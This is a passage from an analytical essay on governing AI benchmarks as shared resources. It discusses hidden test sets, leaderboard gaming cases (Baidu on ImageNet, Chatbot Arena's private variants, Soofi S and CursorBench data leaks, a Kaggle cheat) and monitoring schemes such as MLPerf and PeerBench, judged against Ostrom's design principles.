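A web crawler that collected these files would find no questions to train on. The keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 gigabytes for one older open model, but compression can shrink them to about 350 megabytes, which makes storage manageable.

The method is much less convincing against someone trying to obtain the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have reconstructed text from keys and values, though this works less well on newer model designs. They suggest adding noise or scrambling the numbers. But they also require that a model respond to the numbers nearly as it would to the original question, and that nobody be able to recover that question. These requirements conflict, because if the model responds in the same way, an attacker can ask it to repeat the question.

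Errors in converting the numbers may also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. The evidence that conversion works comes from other teams' experiments on related problems, such as joining the lower half of one network to the upper half of another. The method suits single questions better than conversations or long tasks in which the model acts and sees the results. The owner of a closed model would also have to help with the conversion or run the test.

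Putting a password on the file also protects against accidental scraping, takes almost no effort, and works for every kind of model. The proposed method's one real advantage over a password is that the tester can run the benchmark without ever unlocking the text.

### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues accept that a benchmark's questions have to stay hidden, but they would have the custodian publish its design, which is a statement of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. The custodian would still hide the content, which is the questions, the answers and the rules for turning answers into a score.

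One model for managing a hidden test set is the SAT. The College Board, which runs it, publishes detailed test specifications, the reasons behind them, and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades, including for different demographic groups. A university can therefore judge whether the SAT is useful for admissions without seeing the questions on upcoming tests.

This division is sensible because a custodian can describe a test in detail without giving away the answers. Including who owned the questions and who could see them in FrontierMath's published design would also have helped. Truong and colleagues focus on what a test measures, but the FrontierMath dispute suggests that the design should also cover funding and access.

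AI benchmarks are much less well validated than the SAT, however. The College Board can compare SAT scores with students' grades four years later. A benchmark's makers have to find a comparable outcome, such as whether a model with a higher coding score saves programmers more time, and many have not tried. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Almost half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. Publishing the design of such a test would mostly show that little design work had been done, though embarrassment might lead its makers to do that work.

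A public design also doesn't reveal bad questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By then the benchmark was a year and a half old, and companies had been advertising their scores on it for most of that time. Outside mathematicians might have found many of these errors sooner if they could have read the problems.

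Hidden tests are especially likely to contain wrong answers in the key when their makers select questions that current models get wrong. Suppose 2% of draft questions have a wrong answer in the key. If models fail 20% of the sound questions and all of the faulty ones, and the makers keep only the failures, about 9% of the final test will be faulty. *M-GATE* selects its grammar questions for difficulty, and even the best model did poorly on them. Its linguists checked one another's work, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the difficulty comes from mistakes in the key. Custodians could let independent specialists inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish questions after retiring them.

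Truong and colleagues probably go too far in saying that the scoring rules should be hidden too. Hidden weights can discourage gaming, as the economic models of secrecy suggest, but they also let a custodian favour somebody. If one model scores 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, and another scores the reverse, whoever sets the weights decides which ranks first. NIST publishes its measures of error and hasn't lost its authority.

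A custodian who wants to keep the weights secret for a while could publish a cryptographic hash before testing. The hash is a short code computed from a file containing the weights and some random characters. Nobody can practically work out the file from the hash, and any change to the file would change the hash. When the custodian later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the weights stayed the same.

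### Whether secrecy creates private property

A student with a rented computer can run the same open benchmark as a large company, but the owner of a hidden one can refuse the student access. Branford and Kraft use FrontierMath as an example of how benchmarks have become a tool of power for well-funded institutions. On this view, hiding the questions protects the benchmark by ending its use as a shared resource.

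Ostrom's cases suggest that excluding people can be part of governing a shared resource. Törbel's farmers kept outsiders' cattle off the summer pastures, but the pastures were still a commons because the villagers shared them under common rules. With a benchmark, the valuable shared resource is a believable comparison between models, and a custodian can keep the questions secret while everyone uses the scores.

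FrontierMath shows when private ownership fails to protect a benchmark. Hardin considered private ownership as a remedy for overgrazing, and it works on a pasture because an owner who ruins the land bears the whole loss. OpenAI owned FrontierMath's questions and also competed on the test. Had it trained on them, it would have kept all the benefit of a higher score, while everyone who relied on the benchmark would have shared the damage. Ownership by a competitor therefore preserves the incentive to misuse the benchmark while denying other developers access to the questions.

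The terms of access therefore matter more than who owns the test set. The government owns NIST's photographs, but any developer can submit software, and no developer sees the photographs beforehand. Epoch AI adopted fairer terms for a later project, described in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. The project began with 14 unsolved problems and a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Anyone can read the problems. Nobody has the solutions, so there is no answer key to leak, but a computer program can check a proposed solution.

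Epoch AI charges for access to these checking programs and has committed to offering it uniformly and never exclusively. Each solved problem leaves the benchmark, because its solution will be published and later models could look it up. The fees help to pay for new problems, so those who may use up the problems also help to replace them, broadly in line with Ostrom's principle of proportional costs. Epoch AI lists OpenAI among the funders of this work too, but OpenAI no longer gets a private copy of the test in return.

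The objection still has some force. A researcher who can't read the questions can't study why models fail on them, and developers too small to interest a custodian may never get a score. Users also have little say in how most of these tests work. CASP gives them the most, since its participants meet after every round to discuss the results and the rules. It can be this open because it only needs to keep each round's protein structures secret until the predictions are in.

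## Case studies of rule-breaking, monitoring and sanctions

A limit on submissions or a ban on training with test questions achieves little unless somebody notices breaches and responds. Public cases of rule-breaking are rare, partly because most benchmarks have no written rules. The few known cases differ widely in who noticed the breach and what happened to the offender.

### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

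The ImageNet challenge kept its test answers on a server, whose web page stated a limit of two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got round the limit by creating extra accounts. In a second notice, on 2 June, ImageNet named a team from the Chinese search company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions. It submitted more than 40 times in one five-day period in March.

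The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, apparently after a tip, and contacted the Baidu team three days later. After consulting senior researchers, they told the team on 22 May that its results were not directly comparable with other teams'. They also asked it to stay out of the challenge and off the server for 12 months. The request covered every task in the challenge because the tasks share some data.

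Luck from the extra submissions probably improved Baidu's score only slightly. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 photographs, so a single score has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points when the error rate is about 4.7%. If the 200 submissions were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the best would lower the reported error rate by about 0.18 points. Choosing the best of the 48 permitted submissions would lower it by 0.15. The margins between the leaders were also small. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* put Google's and Microsoft's error rates within 0.14 points of each other.

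The other advantage the organisers described matters more, because a team that can test 40 ideas in a week can use the test set to decide what to work on next, which is adaptive overfitting. In *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, dswalter similarly complains that the extra submissions shifted the contest from inventing better methods to adjusting settings.

Ren Wu, who signed for the team, first apologised for a mistake and added a note to the team's research paper. Baidu then held its own inquiry. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the inquiry had found that a team leader directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that Baidu had dismissed the person. Wu lost his job. He told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

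In his defence, Wu argued that the word "you" in the rule limited each person, and that a rule for teams would have said "your team". On this reading, the paper's five authors could have made about 240 submissions over the period, more than the team's total. But they could have made only 10 in a week, or 20 if the five days in March fell across two weeks, so the team broke the rule even as Wu read it. Five people also had no obvious need for 30 accounts.

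The organisers promised closer monitoring and put the server back online. Their penalty was fairly mild for a breach that had lasted over five months, and the offender's employer imposed the harshest one. A clearer sentence on the server's page would have been easy to add and would have removed Wu's argument, but a limit on teams still fails if nobody checks who owns each account.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

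At Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, the dispute was over whether anyone had broken a rule. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entered the leaderboard in second place. Meta had customised the ranked version to please human voters, and it differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the match results, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies, but it did not announce a penalty.

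Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena itself of favouring large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had begun asking questions in late 2024, when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer matches than its rivals. Their study combined records of 2 million matches involving 243 models. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best result. They found that Meta had tested 27 variants this way on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had tested none.

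LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered the charges one by one.

| Charge | Arena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many private variants. | Any developer may do so, and the policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. | Partly upheld. Arena also promised to state "explicitly" that several variants are allowed, so the old wording was unclear. |
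| Testing ten variants can add about 100 points. | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. | Arena is right about the figure, but its own estimate confirms that there is a gain. |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise. | Both are right, because noise is what makes it worthwhile to enter a model twice. |
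| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data. | Open models account for 40.9%. | The two sides count different things. |
| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate. | The experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. | Arena is right that this does not measure the gain on its own leaderboard. |
| Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, and another's in at most 3.3%. | Arena shows the best models more often, to please its users. | They agree on the practice and disagree on whether it is fair. |
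| Arena quietly retired 205 models and listed only 47 as retired. | Arena will mark retired models clearly. | Upheld in effect. |

The disagreement over open models' share of the data comes from how the models are grouped. Singh and colleagues count models with public parameters separately from fully open-source models, whose data and code are also public. They attribute 29.7% of the data to the first group and 8.9% to the second. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

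As Messing's calculation showed, the gain from private testing shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena collects at least 1,000 before it reports a private result. Against equally strong opponents, a rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, which roughly matches the margins on Cohere's two identical copies. The best of 27 equally good variants would then look about 22 points too strong. If Arena kept those votes and added 2,000 new ones after release, the inflation would fall to about seven points, and if it counted only the new votes it would disappear. (Singh and colleagues' own simulation is hard to rely on, since their text gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.)

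Arena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair where the variants really differ in quality, but less convincing for Llama 4, because Meta had tuned the entry to voters' tastes and released a different model.

Private testing gives companies a data advantage that new votes do not remove. Each variant a company enters collects questions from real users, and the company can train on them. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training on more of Arena's questions may improve a model's performance on new questions of the same kind, as with the distributional route of contamination.

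### What Arena changed

LMArena adopted some of the critics' proposals but kept private testing. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to start publishing a list of retired models in June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard in July. The policy also allows every developer to test several variants before release.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* included new rules that seem to have been adopted in response to the Llama 4 affair. A developer that wants a score at launch for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. A model tested in secret has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release.

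Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and the rules in force in October 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, show how far each one got:

- **Publish every score, including private ones.** Arena still shares private results only with the developer, who can also withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, it will not stop.
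- **Limit private variants, for instance to three at a time.** The rules set no number and mention only the system's capacity.
- **Retire open and closed models at equal rates.** The rules contain no such commitment.
- **Show models fairly.** Public models now typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments that Arena does not spell out.
- **List the models that have been retired.** Arena does this.

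Arena has become less open in one respect, having dropped its promise to share all the leaderboard's votes. Under its current rules, it releases "a fraction of the data" it collects. This could make outside audits harder, since Singh and colleagues relied partly on published match records for theirs. However, Arena publishes a dated record of changes in method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, for instance, it disclosed that a new source of votes had favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and explained the correction.

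### Reworded questions in Soofi S

On 13 July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training data source by source. One small part, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded versions of practice questions, which developers may train on, from 25 benchmarks. Members of the public found reworded test questions from GPQA in it, including the Diamond set, in English and machine-translated German.

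The consortium's software let GPQA in because it selected data by the name "train". GPQA has no practice questions, and Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, files its only set of questions under that name by default. A full check then found that the same mistake had let in three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which the consortium had used for its published scores.

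The consortium had tracked the model's scores throughout training and seen nothing odd. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later stage that included the leaked questions. Over the same stage, the programming test HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and MMLU's science and mathematics subjects by 9.0. These figures don't show whether the leak caused much of the rise on GPQA or very little of it. Droste and colleagues likewise describe the inflation as indistinguishable from real progress.

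No outside body imposed a penalty. By 24 July, 11 days after the release, the consortium had published a revised report in which it apologised, removed the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages of all 16 models without them. It also released a corrected version of QA-base. Droste and colleagues say the rankings did not change.

To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks each source against a list based on the benchmark's original publication. It also searches the training data for runs of words that match the tests. The list should catch this mistake, but the search probably would not have caught it, because the leaked questions had been reworded or translated.

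In The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), project member Nicolas Flores-Herr says the episode shows the value of openness, since nobody could have found the problem if the data had been secret. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is true of this case. The article also reports that a separate evaluation on withheld questions confirmed the model's results. Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium, so this is weaker support than an outsider's test.

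### CursorBench's missing score

In July 2026, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI released a model called Grok 4.5. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that training had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark. Cursor called the exact effect "unclear".

According to the footnote, Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement for this reason and because a larger update of the test was coming. However, the caption of a results chart on its product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, still lists CursorBench beside three public benchmarks. Cursor removed the code from the training data of future models, and by the time of Grok 4.7 it was reporting scores on a new version, CursorBench 4.1.

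In this case, Cursor made the test, helped train the model, and found the leak. Outsiders could not have found it, since they had access to neither the training data nor Cursor's private code. Cursor deserves some credit for admitting a fault that it could probably have kept quiet. But readers have only its word for how the leak happened and whether the new version of the test is free of it.

### Kaggle, Hugging Face and MLPerf

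In all of these cases somebody had to improvise a response. A few organisations have standing procedures instead.

Kaggle's rules allow each contestant one account, cap the number of submissions a day and forbid sharing code privately outside a team. Kaggle can remove an entry from the leaderboard, withhold the prize or close the contestant's account. It used all three penalties after a 2019 contest to predict how quickly stray pets would find homes. The winning team had collected the real outcomes from the pet charity's website and hidden them in its code. To avoid a suspiciously perfect score, the team used them for only about one pet in ten. Another contestant discovered this months later while helping the charity use the winning program. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one member.

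That contestant could find the answers only because he had the winners' code. The score looked plausible, so a custodian who checked scores alone would have missed the rule-breaking.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025, tested thousands of open models on public benchmarks. Anyone who suspected that a model had trained on the tests could open a public discussion, where its makers could reply. If the suspicion seemed justified, the leaderboard flagged the model and hid it from the default view. This is close to the small first penalty that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, because it warns readers and does the developer little lasting harm. It probably did not deter anyone determined to cheat, since a new model under a new name started with a clean record.

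MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run standard AI models. After the submission deadline and before results are published, the entrants, mostly chip makers and cloud companies, examine one another's code and logs. As rivals, they have the expertise to spot violations and a strong motive to look for them. They can object to anything that seems to break the rules. A committee drawn from the entrants settles the objections, and a company whose entry fails the review may have to correct or withdraw it.

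MLPerf's review process would be hard to copy for tests of a model's ability. MLPerf entrants submit the code that produced their result, and another company with the same hardware can rerun it. A comparable review of a language model would have to include its training data, which most developers refuse to show to regulators or competitors.

### PeerBench's deposits and reputations

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose to replace improvised responses with a permanent system run by its users, called PeerBench, and have built a prototype. They compare present practice unfavourably with examinations for people, which have supervisors, identity checks and appeals. In their scheme, volunteers write secret tests and run them on registered models, and other volunteers review the tests. It works roughly as follows:

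1. Test writers and reviewers register with proof of who they are and pay a deposit.
2. A writer submits a test together with a cryptographic hash that fixes its content.
3. The writer runs the test on every registered model and keeps the records.
4. At least three randomly chosen reviewers see small parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
5. The system retires old or poor tests and publishes them with all the answers and reviews, so that anyone can look for misconduct.
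6. People who cheat, or who persistently disagree with the consensus, lose their deposit. The money goes to those who have contributed honestly.

A test's weight in the final scores is max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *ρ*/100)), where *q* is its average rating and *ρ* is its writer's reputation. A test rated 1 has a weight of 0.7 if its writer is a newcomer with a reputation of 0, while a test rated 0 has a weight of 0.6 if its writer has a reputation of 200. A respected contributor's mediocre test can therefore count almost as much as a stranger's good one. Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as an example that others can revise.

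The reward for reviewers looks like a more serious flaw. Their reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the consensus, and they can see the ratings others have already given the same test. A reviewer would therefore do well by copying those ratings without reading anything, and would lose standing for correctly spotting a fault that everyone else had missed. Because confiscated deposits go to other members, people can also profit from convictions. In Ostrom's laboratory games, players who could fine one another without talking first used fines so freely that they ended up poorer.

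Deposits are required from test writers and reviewers, whereas the contamination that Wohnig and colleagues want to stop mostly benefits developers. The penalty for a proven leak of test data is disqualification, with no smaller penalty for a first offence. Although Wohnig and colleagues complain about missing appeals, their own procedure has no stage at which an accused participant can contest a decision.

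Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that if PeerBench tests each model as it arrives, a company can collect the questions when its first model takes the test and train its second on them. Testing all models at once on questions that are never reused avoids this, but developers have to wait, and writers have to supply new questions for every round. The prototype tests models as they arrive because this is faster, and retiring old questions should eventually correct a new model's score.

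### A rule about audit trails

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm that needs far fewer resources, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would have to say how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain and what they did to limit leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers should also see a separate score for that part.

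Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 tasks whose solutions are known to be on the web, and 280 of the other 400. It scores 74% overall and 70% on the other 400. The difference doesn't measure contamination, because the tasks with published solutions may also be easier, but a buyer who sees both scores will put less trust in a two-point lead over another model.

Developers already disclose some evidence of memorisation in small print. Ganhotra cites a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, marked with an asterisk, that laboratories have seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 about problems that its memorisation checks had flagged. Both companies published the scores anyway. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, it published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could calculate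 a score using only the sound tasks.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test without describing its contents or giving any other company's score. Cursor's footnote on Grok 4.5 would meet part of the standard because it discloses the leak, but it gives no estimate of the effect and no score on unaffected tasks.

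Because the rule is a norm, it depends on journals, reporters and buyers ignoring scores that have no audit trail. They have often failed to do so, although they could start without anyone's permission.

### The cases against Ostrom's principles

The table rates the cases and arrangements against four of Ostrom's design principles. The ratings are rough judgements, and the two proposals are rated only as written.

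| Case or arrangement | Monitoring | Graduated sanctions | Collective choice | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2015 | Partial: organisers acted after more than five months | Partial: public notice, then a request to stay away for a year | Weak: organisers set the limit | Weak: Baidu's message appeared, but there was no appeal |
| Chatbot Arena | Good: competitors and academics checked the records | Partial: provisional scores, then removal until a new test | Partial: critics changed some rules, and Arena decides | Partial: a public exchange without a neutral judge |
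| Soofi S | Good: anyone could read the data | None from outside | None | Good in practice: corrected within 11 days |
| CursorBench | Weak: only the company could check | None from outside | None | None |
| Kaggle | Good: contestants and staff both look for cheating | Good: from a lost entry to a permanent ban | Weak: Kaggle and the contest's sponsor write the rules | Partial: Kaggle decides |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Good: anyone could raise a suspicion | Partial: a flag, with little beyond it | Partial: users discussed flags, and staff decided | Good: an open discussion for each charge |
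| MLPerf | Good: entrants inspect one another's work | Partial: correction or withdrawal | Good: members write the rules | Good: a committee hears objections before publication |
| PeerBench (proposal) | Good | Partial: lost reputation and deposits, but immediate disqualification for leaks | Good | Weak |
| Audit trail (proposal) | Partial: readers get the evidence but have to use it | None | None | None |

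Monitoring has the best ratings, and in nearly every row with a good rating the monitors were users or rivals. This fits Cox and colleagues' results on accountable monitors. But monitoring worked only where outsiders could inspect something besides a score, such as the winners' code, the match records or the training data.

Collective choice is much weaker, because developers have a formal say only in MLPerf and, on paper, in PeerBench. The Arena dispute suggests why organisers might hesitate to give developers a say. Cohere's complaint led to better rules, but the largest companies benefit most from unlimited private testing and would presumably vote to keep it.

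We cannot tell from the table which of these features makes an arrangement work. MLPerf rates well on every feature, but it measures something unusually easy to check, and its members interact over repeated rounds. Hugging Face closed its leaderboard in 2025 despite good monitoring and open discussion.

### Breaches that nobody caught

These cases are a poor sample of all breaches because they include only those that somebody caught or admitted. Suppose 20 of 100 open models and 20 of 100 closed models have trained on a test. If outsiders detect half of the cases among open models but only one in twenty among closed models, the public record will contain ten open models and one closed model. Anyone relying on that record would think developers of open models were ten times as careless.

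The known cases probably also overstate the share of honest mistakes. Droste and colleagues had published the data that revealed their breach, and Cursor reported itself. A developer who had deliberately trained on a test would do neither. The cases also don't show whether penalties deter anyone, because there is no evidence of breaches that developers considered but decided against.

Because of this bias, withdrawing a score whenever somebody finds a leak would mainly penalize developers that publish their data, while secretive rivals keep their inflated scores. Developers that admit leaks would be at a similar disadvantage. If a hidden leak has a 5% chance of being caught, hiding it carries a smaller expected penalty than admitting it, unless the penalty for hiding it is more than 20 times as large.
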